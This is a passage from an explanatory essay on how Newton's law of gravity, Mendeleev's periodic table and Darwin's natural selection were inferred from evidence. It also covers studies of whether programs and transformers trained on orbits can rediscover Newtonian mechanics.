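4. An inverse-square force would be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times stronger at the Earth's surface, so a body there should fall 3,600 times as far in a minute. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so in one second it should fall 1/3,600 of that distance, which is 15.01 feet again.

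Huygens had used pendulums to find that a body at Paris falls 15.10 feet in its first second. Newton made a small allowance for the Sun's pull on the Moon, which raised his own figure to 15.09.

This agreement was less exact than it looks. The calculated fall depends on the cube of the Moon's distance, and most of the values Newton listed, from 59 to about 60½ Earth radii, imply a fall of 14.3 to 15.5 feet. Brahe's value of 56½ implies only 12.6 feet, but Newton rejected it because Brahe had misjudged how the atmosphere bends moonlight. The test succeeded to within about 5 per cent, which is still hard to attribute to chance.

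Newton concluded that the force on the Moon is ordinary gravity. If it were a separate force with the same strength at the Earth's surface, both forces would act on falling bodies, which would drop 30 feet in the first second.

Ptolemy had already put the Moon at 59 Earth radii, and astronomers had known the length of the month since antiquity. To compare the Moon's fall with a stone's, Newton also needed the Earth's size in feet and the distance a stone falls in a second, which closer study of Brahe's observations could not have supplied. He credited the Earth's circumference only to "the French", but his figure is exactly 360 times the length of a degree that Jean Picard published in 1671 after a survey north of Paris. Sailors commonly counted 60 English miles to a degree, but the correct figure is about 69. With the sailors' value, the Moon's calculated fall would have been only 13 feet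 in a minute, and the test would have seemed to fail.

### From the planets to all bodies

Newton also needed to know whether gravity pulls on all materials alike. Kepler's third law was some evidence, because planets of different sizes all fit one rule, but he wanted a more precise test. He made two equal round wooden boxes and hung them on threads 11 feet long. He filled one with wood and put an equal weight of gold at the centre of the other. The boxes had the same shape, so the air slowed them equally. He set them swinging side by side, and they kept time for a long while. He did the same with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat.

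A pendulum's period depends on the ratio of its weight to its mass, which is its resistance to being accelerated. If gold weighed one part in a thousand more than wood of the same mass, a gold pendulum would gain one swing in 2,000 on a wooden one. Each swing there and back took about 3.7 seconds, so after half an hour the two would have been a quarter of a swing apart. Newton was confident he would have detected a difference of this size.

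Newton thought that astronomy could provide a test as precise as his pendulum experiments. If the Sun pulled one of Jupiter's moons more strongly, relative to its mass, than it pulled Jupiter, the moon's orbit would be off-centre. Newton claimed that a difference of one part in a thousand would shift the orbit of the outermost moon by a fifth of that moon's distance from Jupiter. This was a large overestimate. By the modern theory of disturbed orbits, the shift would be about a quarter of one per cent of that distance, which astronomers of his time could not have detected. The pendulum experiments therefore provided evidence that astronomical observations could not yet provide.

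The remaining steps were generalisations. Newton's third law of motion is that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, so if the Sun pulls Jupiter, Jupiter pulls the Sun. His rule at the start of Book III was that qualities found in all bodies within reach of experiment belong to all bodies everywhere. He concluded that every particle of matter attracts every other. He answered the objection that nobody sees stones attract each other by saying that the force is too weak to notice, because a stone is so much smaller than the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798.

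Huygens agreed with Newton that gravity reaches the Moon, weakens with the square of the distance and is the same kind of force that holds the planets. He rejected the attraction between all particles because he saw no mechanism that could produce it. In 1689 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offered a rival theory in which a rotating fluid carries the planets around the Sun. It also gave an inverse-square attraction towards the Sun, so astronomers could not use the planets' orbits to choose between the two theories. Newton argued against such fluids partly from experiments with balls falling through water and air, which showed that a fluid's resistance increases with its density. Comets cross the solar system in all directions without slowing noticeably, so he argued that the space between the planets must be almost empty.

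### Duhem's objection

In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that Newton could not have derived his law from Kepler's laws, because the law contradicts them, and a conclusion validly deduced from true premises cannot contradict those premises. If all bodies attract one another, the planets disturb each other's motion, so they do not follow exact ellipses or sweep out exactly equal areas in equal times. Even a lone planet would depart slightly from the third law, because it pulls on the Sun too. Jupiter, with about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, completes its orbit about two days sooner than a body of negligible mass would at the same mean distance.

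Newton knew about the conflict. In a revision of his 1684 tract, he wrote that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". When he stated the sixth phenomenon, he also admitted that he was ignoring small errors in the Moon's motion.

Smith and the philosopher William Harper have both replied to objections of this kind, mainly by arguing that Newton's inferences still work when the premises are only nearly true. Newton proved that if a planet sweeps out nearly equal areas, the force on it points nearly to the centre, and that if its aphelion hardly moves, the power in the force law is close to 2. For example, neither Kepler's set of distances nor Boulliau's fits the third law exactly, but both give a power within 0.005 of 2. Harper also stresses that different phenomena give matching values for the same quantity, as the third law and the fixed aphelia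 independently do for the power.

Newton then treated the law as exact until new phenomena showed otherwise, so every remaining deviation could be used to test it. If the law is right, each deviation must have a definite cause, such as the pull of another body, and must be the size that cause would produce.

The Moon's motion was a severe test of Newton's law. The farthest point of its orbit advances by about 3 degrees a month. If only the Earth acted on the Moon, this would require gravity to weaken with distance to the power of about 2.016 instead of 2. Newton attributed the advance to the Sun, but his calculation of the Sun's effect gave only half the observed motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most glaring of the theory's loose ends. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a small term to the law of gravity to account for the other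 half. He withdrew the proposal two years later, after a more complete calculation from the original law gave nearly the full motion. This improvement came from better mathematics and required no new observations of the Moon. Later, errors in the predicted position of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune, but a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until general relativity.

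The reply is convincing for the Sun's inverse-square pull, which Newton's evidence supported well even though no planet follows Kepler's laws exactly. It is less convincing for the claim that all particles of matter attract each other, which went well beyond the evidence of 1687 and which Huygens had reason to doubt. Most of the support for that claim came later, as astronomers explained one deviation after another.

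### Programs that search for the law

Researchers have tried to make computers repeat parts of this work. An early example is BACON, a program that Pat Langley introduced in 1977 and developed with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It looks for a combination of measured quantities that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. The table applies these rules to Kepler's distances, as *The Mathematical Principles* gives them, with the Earth's distance and period both set to 1:

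| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.611 | 0.625 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.004 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.197 | 11.862 | 0.438 | 2.277 | 0.997 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.457 | 0.323 | 3.070 | 0.991 |

A planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its period, P, rise together, so BACON first computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant to within 1 per cent. This is Kepler's third law. But BACON's designers had already chosen the two quantities to compare, and astronomers had already worked out the planets' distances from the Sun. The law also describes a regularity in the orbits and does not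 involve a force.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, inferred a force from orbits. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a neural network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing. For each pair of bodies, the network calculated a vector from their separation and one adjustable number for each body. It then added the vectors acting on each body and divided by that body's number to get an acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the numbers until these accelerations matched the real ones.

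The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent, but it was not a readable formula. Lemos and colleagues therefore used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Newton's inverse-square law scored highest among more than 100 million candidates. The adjustable numbers were the masses, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The least accurate masses were those of bodies that barely affect anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Newton had the same difficulty, and his list of masses covers only the Sun, Jupiter, Saturn and the Earth, all of which have bodies orbiting them.

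Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second law of motion (force equals mass times acceleration) into the program by dividing the force on each body by a single number for that body. They built in his third law by making the two forces between each pair of bodies equal and opposite. They also rotated the data at random so that no direction in space would be special. They acknowledge that the method would not have worked without such assumptions. The data also depended on Newton's theory, because HORIZONS positions come from a gravitational model of the solar system that NASA fits to observations. The program found the form of the force and the masses of the bodies on its own.

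### Transformers trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict where each planet would go next. The transformer had 109 million adjustable parameters and none of Newton's mechanics built in. It predicted the motions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

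The researchers then asked whether the transformer had an inductive bias toward Newtonian mechanics. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it has few examples. They retrained the transformer on 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force on a planet, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Five samples produced five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

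The comparison somewhat favoured the simple method, which was given each planet's mass. The transformer could not have worked out the mass from the positions, because a planet's own mass had no effect on its simulated orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a wrong law. In a smaller test, they used three language models that newer ones have since replaced: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers for the other positions were poor.

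Representing forces would have done little to help the transformer predict its training data. The simulation left out the gravitational pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, without the deviations that eventually confirmed Newton's theory. For these orbits, Kepler's laws and Newton's law predict the same positions, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, obtained a different result by changing three things. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal map. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. At first this made small errors build up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding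 random noise to the training positions largely fixed the problem.

The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions the transformer can use. To find out what it had learned, the researchers tested whether simple weighted sums of its internal values matched known physical quantities. With 100 past positions, they could recover the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two past positions, they could recover the force more accurately than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. This makes sense because two positions show where the planet would go in a straight line, and the remaining correction depends on the force. Newton calculated the Moon's fall in much the same way.

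Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that in Newtonian mechanics the current position and velocity determine the later motion. They also had to know which quantities to look for, since the transformer did not output a law. The version with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who judged the two versions only by their predictions would have kept that one, which fitted ellipses.

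## Mendeleev's periodic table and the elements it predicted

The periodic table arranges the chemical elements in groups with similar behaviour. Dmitri Mendeleev, a chemist in St Petersburg, published his first version in 1869. He had noticed that chemical properties recur at intervals when the elements are listed in order of atomic weight, which is the mass of one atom on a scale where hydrogen is about 1. He called this the periodic law. Like Kepler's third law, it described a pattern that nobody could yet explain. Mendeleev used it to predict undiscovered elements.

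### The record in 1869

Mendeleev's first table, reprinted in *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic chemistry papers, lists 63 elements. One of them, didymium, turned out to be a mixture of two. Chemists knew how most of these elements behaved, including their valence, the number of bonds an atom can make. For example, a sodium atom combines with one atom of chlorine, a magnesium atom with two and an aluminium atom with three.

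Atomic weights were harder to establish. Chemists could weigh the amount of an element that combines with 8 grams of oxygen, which they called its equivalent. For calcium this is 20 grams. Oxygen's atomic weight is 16, so if lime contains one atom of calcium for each atom of oxygen, calcium's atomic weight is 40, and if it contains two, calcium's atomic weight is 20. Both ratios fit the measured equivalent.

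In 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro worked out a consistent set of atomic weights from Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 proposal that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. The proposal means that chemists can compare the weights of molecules by weighing equal volumes of gas. Cannizzaro took an element's atomic weight to be the smallest amount of it in a molecule of any of its compounds. Chemists from many countries met at Karlsruhe in 1860 to discuss the confusion over atomic weights, and copies of Cannizzaro's pamphlet circulated there. The meeting ended without agreement, but his system cleared up most of the confusion within a few years.

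Mendeleev was at Karlsruhe. In a lecture of 1889, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, he used six metals to show what the change had made possible:

| Metals | Equivalents | Atomic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, calcium | 39, 20 | 39, 40 |
| Rubidium, strontium | 85, 43.5 | 85, 87 |
| Caesium, barium | 133, 68.5 | 133, 137 |

Potassium, rubidium and caesium behave alike, and so do calcium, strontium and barium. Ordering the elements by atomic weight puts each metal of the potassium group just before one of the calcium group. This pattern disappears when the elements are ordered by equivalent weight instead.

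Mendeleev said he had also depended on two other bodies of work. Chemists had found regular differences in atomic weight between similar elements, such as the steps of 16 from lithium (7) to sodium (23) to potassium (39). New studies of rare elements had revealed unexpected relationships, such as vanadium's resemblance to both phosphorus and chromium.

### Other chemists with the same record

Several people found similar patterns in the 1860s. According to *Dmitri Mendeleev and the Periodic System* (2021), others had already arranged the elements by atomic weight, suggested changes to some of the weights and left gaps for missing elements. In 1862 the French geologist Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois plotted the elements along a spiral on a cylinder, so that similar ones lined up vertically. The journal that published his work left out the diagram. In 1865 the English chemist John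 Newlands proposed a "law of octaves", in which properties repeat at every eighth element, but it grouped cobalt and nickel with fluorine and chlorine.

Some of these chemists made predictions too. Scerri and Worrall (2001) point out in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that William Odling left spaces in 1864 that gallium and germanium would later fill. Newlands predicted an element with an atomic weight of 73, which is slightly closer to germanium's 72.6 than Mendeleev's prediction of 72.

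The German chemist Lothar Meyer had essentially the same table as Mendeleev, but he thought it rash to change accepted atomic weights on such uncertain grounds. Mendeleev was willing to change them. He treated the periodic law as a law of nature and was prepared to conclude that measurements that conflicted with it were wrong.

### Correcting the atomic weights

Indium shows how Mendeleev used the table to choose between possible weights. Its equivalent was about 38, and its atomic weight depended on the formula of its oxide. Mendeleev's 1871 paper, also called *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, goes through the possibilities (R stands for the element):

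- With R₂O the weight would be 38, but potassium already occupied that place.
- With RO it would be 76, but the group has no gap between zinc (65) and strontium (87).
- With R₂O₃ it would be 114, which fits a gap between cadmium (112) and tin (118).
- With RO₂ it would be 152, but the gap in that group required an element of about 162.
- With R₂O₅ it would be 190, but the neighbouring elements in that group form acidic oxides, and indium's oxide is weakly basic.

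Mendeleev chose 114 as indium's atomic weight, close to the modern value of 114.8. Later measurements of indium's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree, supported his choice. He also doubled uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240, close to the modern value of 238.

Beryllium's atomic weight was about 9 or 13.5, depending on the formula of its oxide. The higher value would have put it between carbon (12) and nitrogen (14), where the table had no room. Lars Fredrik Nilson and Otto Pettersson had argued for the formula that gave the higher value, but their own measurements of beryllium chloride vapour led to the lower one. This result was good evidence for the table because it did not depend on the table and contradicted what Nilson and Pettersson had expected. But Mendeleev's choice of 9 was less daring than he later suggested, since Odling, Newlands and de Chancourtois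 had all used that value before him.

Mendeleev's prediction about tellurium was wrong. Tellurium resembles sulphur and selenium, while iodine resembles chlorine and bromine, so tellurium has to come before iodine. But tellurium had the higher atomic weight, 128 against 127. Mendeleev put tellurium first anyway and announced that its true weight must lie between 123 and 126. In 1883 Bohuslav Brauner reported a value near 125, which Mendeleev welcomed as confirmation, but a result that agrees with a theory is weaker evidence when the experimenter knows which answer the theory requires. Brauner's later measurements gave a range of values, and he concluded that tellurium was not a single element. The old measurements were right, and the modern values are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine.

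### Predicting a missing element

Mendeleev's rule for estimating the properties of a missing element was to average those of the elements above and below it in its group and on either side of it in its row. He tested the rule on selenium, whose atomic weight was already known. The weights of its neighbours, sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), average 78.6, and the accepted weight was 79.

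The same rule works for the element he called eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit word for "one", because it belonged one place below silicon:

1. The elements above and below it are silicon (28) and tin (118).
2. On its right is arsenic (75). On its left is another missing element, eka-aluminium, which Mendeleev put at 68.
3. The average of the four is 72.25. Mendeleev published a weight of about 72.
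4. He estimated its atomic volume, the atomic weight divided by the density, at 13, between zinc's 9 and arsenic's 14. Its density should therefore be 72/13, or about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

Mendeleev did not always follow this rule. For eka-boron he reasoned from the elements in its row, and his predicted atomic weight of 44 is midway between those of calcium (40) and titanium (48). Scerri and Worrall calculate that the rule gives 70.9 for eka-aluminium, which is higher than the value Mendeleev published. He never explained the difference.

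Chemists found all three elements within 15 years. The table compares Mendeleev's estimates of 1870 and 1871 with modern measurements. The predicted density of eka-boron is his estimate of its atomic weight divided by his estimate of its atomic volume.

| Predicted element | Found as | Atomic weight: predicted, actual | Atomic volume: predicted, actual | Density: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
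| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68, 69.7 | 11.5, 11.8 | 6.0, 5.9 |
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44, 45.0 | 15, 15.0 | 2.9, 3.0 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72, 72.6 | 13, 13.6 | 5.5, 5.3 |

Mendeleev also expected the oxide of eka-silicon to have a density of about 4.7. Clemens Winkler, who discovered germanium, measured 4.703.

The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran identified gallium by its spectrum, without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. His first measurement of its density gave 4.7, well below the predicted value. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified the metal, measured again and got 5.9. *The process of discovery*, a study of Mendeleev's work, concludes that more accurate measurement proved Mendeleev correct. Mendeleev's predictions may have influenced Brauner's work on tellurium, but they probably did not influence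 the second gallium measurement. Lecoq de Boisbaudran suspected Mendeleev of trying to claim credit for his discovery, so he had little reason to help him, and the modern density is also 5.9.

### The predictions that failed

Some of Mendeleev's predictions about these three elements were wrong. He expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of aluminium (660°C) and indium (about 156°C), but it is 30°C, low enough for the metal to melt in the hand. In 1879 he argued that the table should have led chemists to expect this low melting point, using a pattern he had never mentioned before. He also expected germanium to be very hard to melt, but it melts at about 940°C.

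Mendeleev's other predictions had mixed success. Scerri and Worrall give no overall score, because the result depends on what counts as a separate prediction, but they cite a list by the historian William Brock of nine further predictions, with five successes and four failures. Adding the famous three gives eight successes out of twelve. *The process of discovery* lists six more elements from the 1871 paper and accepts only one as a near match, eka-manganese (predicted weight 100) for technetium (99). *Mendeleev's predictions* concludes that his successes outweigh his failures.

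Part of the disagreement is about how close a prediction has to be. Mendeleev predicted atomic weights of 190, 220 and 235 for elements that Brock matches with rhenium (186), francium (223) and protactinium (231). All three predictions are within about 2 per cent, as close as his prediction for gallium. But eka-caesium (predicted weight 175) and eka-niobium (146) have no counterparts. Mendeleev had not allowed for the rare earths, a long series of very similar metals that fills that part of the table.

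Mendeleev's predictions were worst when he went beyond the range of known elements. In 1904 he predicted that the ether, a substance that many physicists thought carried light, was a gas lighter than hydrogen. He estimated its weight from the ratios between neighbouring gases in one group. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He guessed that the next ratio would be 23.6 and divided helium's weight of 4 by it, which gave the new element a weight of 0.17. No such element exists. When a gap in the table has four known neighbours, they limit the possible values for the missing element, but here he had only three ratios, which did little to determine a fourth and could not show that another element existed.

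### The noble gases

Mendeleev did not foresee the noble gases (helium, neon, argon, krypton and xenon), which hardly react with anything. He predicted elements from known members of the same group, so he could find a gap within a group but not a whole missing group. A clue had appeared in 1868, when astronomers saw a line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element and attributed it to a new one, helium. In 1889 Mendeleev still called helium "imaginary" and thought the line probably came from a familiar element under unusual conditions.

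In January 1895 Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay described argon to the Royal Society. The speed of sound in the gas indicated that its molecules were single atoms, which gave an atomic weight of about 40. The periodic table had no place for it. Mendeleev suggested that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered whether it was a mixture of 93.3 per cent of an element of weight 37 and 6.7 per cent of one of weight 82. They had chosen the proportions to make the average 40, and the idea won no support because there was no other evidence for it.

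Ramsay later proposed a new group for the noble gases, between the halogens (such as fluorine and chlorine) and the alkali metals (such as lithium and sodium). Mendeleev accepted it in 1900 and came to see it as a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall agree that it was a real test, because each gas had to have an atomic weight between its two neighbours' weights. Four of the five gases do, including neon, which Ramsay predicted in 1897 and found in 1898. But argon, at 39.9, is heavier than potassium, at 39.1. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon's weight as 38, which hides the problem.

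Even so, the fit is hard to attribute to luck. Suppose, for this calculation only, that each of the five weights was equally likely to fall anywhere between hydrogen and caesium. The chance that at least four would land in different gaps between a halogen (or hydrogen) and the next alkali metal is about one in a thousand.

### Whether the predictions counted for more

Philosophers have used Mendeleev's table to argue about whether successfully predicting new facts supports a theory more than accommodating known ones. Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that it does. On his account, chemists doubted Mendeleev's predictions in 1871 but were confident in his prediction of germanium after they had found gallium and scandium. By his count, the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, so he thought the change made sense only if the two successful predictions carried special weight. Peter Lipton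 agreed, writing that "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". Both pointed out that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after these two discoveries.

Scerri and Worrall looked up the citation for the medal, which the Society had awarded jointly to Mendeleev and Meyer, who had not predicted any elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and does not mention the new ones. They also found little sign that chemists were certain germanium would be discovered. In 1877 William Crookes wrote that chemists should await it "with anxious interest" because of what it would reveal about the theory. His remark counts against Maher's claim about confidence, but it also shows that at least one leading chemist saw the prediction as an important test.

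The historian Stephen Brush studied how chemists received the law. He found that journals mentioned it much more often after the discovery of gallium, and concluded that a predicted element counted for more than an accommodated one, though "not thirty-one times as much". He ranked the law's description of the known elements first among chemists' reasons for accepting it, followed by its corrections to atomic weights and then its predictions of new elements.

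Scerri and Worrall argue that Brush's own figures undermine his case for prediction. Of 244 textbooks from 1871 to 1890, 76 mention the periodic law, and only 43 of those mention its successful predictions. But these numbers can also support Brush, because more than half of the books that discussed the law mentioned these predictions, which concerned only three of more than sixty elements. The counts show that prediction was not the only reason chemists accepted the table, but they cannot show how much each reason contributed.

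Scerri and Worrall themselves think that a known fact supports a theory as strongly as a prediction does, provided that nobody used the fact to build the theory. Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium independently of Mendeleev's prediction and could have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. Scerri and Worrall think it would be "frankly bizarre" to say that gallium would then have supported the table less.

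This is convincing if everyone knows which facts Mendeleev used, but in practice that was hard to tell. He drew at least 65 versions of the table and never stated the law precisely, so he had many chances to adjust the arrangement to fit the elements he knew. Gallium had not been discovered when he predicted it, so the prediction assured other chemists that he had not just fitted the table to known elements. Without it, they could have been sure of this only by reconstructing how he had worked.

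### The reason for the order

In 1889 Mendeleev admitted that "we do not comprehend the rationale of the periodic law". Chemists also could not reliably count missing elements from the atomic weights, because the weights rise unevenly from one element to the next. In his table of 1904, the successive increases from calcium to manganese are 4.0, 4.0, 3.3, 0.7 and 2.9. The French chemist Adolphe Wurtz noted in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same weight, so if cobalt had been unknown, chemists would have had no reason to look for it based on the table.

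Henry Moseley, a physicist at Manchester, found a better way to order the elements in 1913. He fired electrons at samples of different elements and used a crystal to separate the X-rays they gave off by wavelength. For the strongest X-rays, the frequency f follows a simple rule:

√f = k(Z − 1)

Here k is nearly the same for every element, and Z is the atomic number, a whole number that rises by one from each element to the next and equals the number of units of positive charge in the atom's nucleus. For example, cobalt is slightly heavier than nickel, but its chemistry places it before nickel. In modern measurements, cobalt's strongest X-rays have a wavelength of 1.789 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and nickel's 1.658. Frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, so √f is 1.039 times as large for nickel as for cobalt. If cobalt is number 27 and nickel 28, the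 rule gives a ratio of 27/26, or 1.038.

Atomic number also puts tellurium (52) before iodine (53) and argon (18) before potassium (19), as their chemistry requires. Gaps in the sequence showed how many elements were missing. In 1914 Moseley reported gaps at 43, 61 and 75, which technetium, promethium and rhenium later filled.

Atomic weight had worked as a substitute for nuclear charge because the two usually increase together. It sometimes fails because most elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms with the same nuclear charge but different masses, and the measured weight is an average. Argon on Earth is heavier than potassium because nearly all of it is argon-40, most of which came from the radioactive decay of potassium. Niels Bohr's model of the atom and later quantum mechanics explained why properties recur. Electrons occupy successive shells around the nucleus, and elements in the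 same group usually have similar arrangements of outer electrons.

Mendeleev could not have measured atomic numbers in 1869, because Wilhelm Röntgen did not discover X-rays until 1895.

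## Darwin's theory of natural selection and the natural history record

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Charles Darwin arrived at the idea in 1838 and published it in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He used it to explain how new species develop from older ones, which naturalists then called transmutation. Much of his evidence came from other people's books, but he also brought home specimens from a voyage round the world and later ran his own experiments.

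### The Beagle collections

In the introduction to *The Origin of Species*, Darwin traced his interest in the origin of species to his years as naturalist on HMS Beagle, from 1831 to 1836. During the voyage he adopted many of the views of the geologist Charles Lyell, who held that slow causes still at work today had shaped the Earth. Lyell rejected transmutation. Hodge (2010), in *Darwin, the Galapagos and his Changing Thoughts About Species Origins*, explains that Lyell instead believed each species began separately, in one place, with fixed characters suited to the local conditions.

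Darwin visited the Galapagos Islands in September and October 1835 and did not notice most of what later made them famous. According to Sulloway's *Darwin's Conversion* (1982), he recognised only six of the thirteen species of Galapagos finch as finches, and he took another for a wren. He had to borrow his shipmates' labelled birds to work out which islands his own finches came from. He also could not tell whether the islands' birds also lived on the nearest mainland, because he had never been to the coast north of Lima.

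Specialists in London began identifying Darwin's birds and fossils early in 1837. The ornithologist John Gould compared the birds with museum collections and eventually found that 25 of the 26 Galapagos land birds were new to science and lived only on those islands, but they resembled American birds. Darwin had thought his four kinds of mockingbird were probably varieties, but Gould found that three were separate species. The anatomist Richard Owen identified Darwin's South American fossils as giant relatives of animals that still live there, such as armadillos and llamas, though the "llama" later proved to belong to an extinct group. Darwin met Gould in early March and opened his first notebook on transmutation in July.

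The Galapagos birds were hard to reconcile with Lyell's theory, which implied that islands with similar conditions should have similar species. The Cape Verde Islands, off Africa, have a similar climate and volcanic ground to the Galapagos, but their species resemble African ones, while the Galapagos species resemble American ones. This pattern would be expected if colonists arrived from the nearest continent and then changed.

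Historians disagree about when Darwin changed his mind. In his notes on the mockingbirds he wrote that such facts "would undermine the stability of Species". Sulloway dated the notes to June or July 1836, using Darwin's other catalogues and the misspellings "occassion" and "Pacifick", which Darwin used consistently for only part of the voyage. Sulloway reads the remark as a passing doubt, while Hodge thinks Darwin already favoured transmutation. Both regard Gould's identifications as decisive. But Gould, Owen and Lyell knew of the new identifications before Darwin did, and none of them drew his conclusion, and Owen later became one of his fiercest opponents.

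### Malthus and the four premises

The birds and fossils suggested that species change, but did not show how. In late September 1838 Darwin read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which argued that an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years and soon outgrows its food supply. Darwin applied this to all living things. His argument has four premises:

1. **Individuals of a species differ.** Breeders had described this at length in domestic animals and plants. Darwin had little direct evidence for wild species when he wrote his first drafts, as Fisher points out in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of a 1930 book on genetics and selection.
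2. **Offspring inherit many of these differences.** Breeders depended on this whenever they chose which animals to mate.
3. **More offspring are born than can survive.** Carl Linnaeus had calculated in the eighteenth century that an annual plant with only two seeds, each of which did the same, would have about a million descendants after 20 years (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).
4. **Some of the differences affect which individuals survive and breed.** The breeder John Sebright had written in 1809 that a severe winter or a shortage of food, by killing weak animals, does the work of skilful selection.

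If all four premises are true, helpful differences will become more common. By 1838 each premise had some support in print, but the evidence for the fourth was weak. Nobody had measured selection in a wild population, and the *Origin* offered "imaginary illustrations", such as wolves hunting deer in a hard season. Much better evidence came from the Galapagos in 1977, when a drought killed about 85 per cent of the medium ground finches on one small island. The survivors had deeper beaks on average, which helped them crack the large, hard seeds that remained, and their chicks inherited the deeper beaks.

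The four premises also do not show that small changes can add up to a new species. Darwin based that claim on the great lengths of time in Lyell's geology and the distribution of living and fossil species. This evidence supported common descent whether or not natural selection was its main cause.

### Barnacles, pigeons and seeds

Darwin wrote out his theory in a sketch of 1842 and a longer essay of 1844. He then spent much of the next 15 years collecting evidence that was not in existing books.

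From 1846 to 1854, Darwin dissected and classified barnacles, which he described in four volumes. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker that he found slight variation whenever he closely compared the same organ in many individuals. This gave him the evidence from wild species that he had lacked for his first premise, though he admitted that barnacles might be unusually variable.

In 1855 Darwin began to keep pigeons. He argued that the main breeds all came from the rock pigeon, even though a fantail can have 30 or 40 tail feathers and most pigeons have 12 or 14. Many breeders believed that each main breed came from its own wild species. Darwin crossed white fantails with black barbs, another breed, and then crossed their offspring with one another. One of the grandchildren had the blue plumage, white rump and barred wings of a wild rock pigeon. Darwin's claim that breeders had produced differences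 as large as those between wild species depended on the breeds' common origin.

If each species arose only once, plants must have been able to reach remote islands, so Darwin tested whether seeds could survive in seawater. PBS's *Does Sea-Water Kill Seeds?* explains that the alternatives were lost land bridges or several separate creations of the same species. Darwin kept seeds in bottles of artificial seawater, while the botanist Miles Berkeley kept others in the sea at Ramsgate. Darwin reported their combined results in *On the Action of Sea-water on the Germination of Seeds* (1857). Of 87 kinds, 23 did not survive 28 days in the water. Capsicum survived best, with 30 of 56 seeds germinating after 137 days.

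But nearly all the seeds sank within days. Darwin then tried 34 plants with ripe fruit attached, and only one floated for a month. He assumed that some plants would float for 10 days on currents that averaged 33 miles a day, and concluded that they could cross about 300 miles of sea, which is not far enough to reach the Galapagos, more than 500 miles from South America.

Drying the plants first made a large difference. The *Origin*, whose text is on Darwin Online, suggests that floods might leave branches to dry on a river bank before washing them out to sea. In Darwin's tests, 18 of 94 dried plants floated for more than 28 days. He multiplied this fraction by the share of seeds that survived 28 days in salt water:

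(18/94) × (64/87) ≈ 0.14

Darwin estimated that the seeds of about 14 per cent of a country's plants could drift 924 miles (28 days at 33 miles a day) and still germinate. The calculation assumes that whether a plant floats is unrelated to whether its seeds tolerate salt. It shows only that such journeys were possible, since he had not traced any plant across an ocean.

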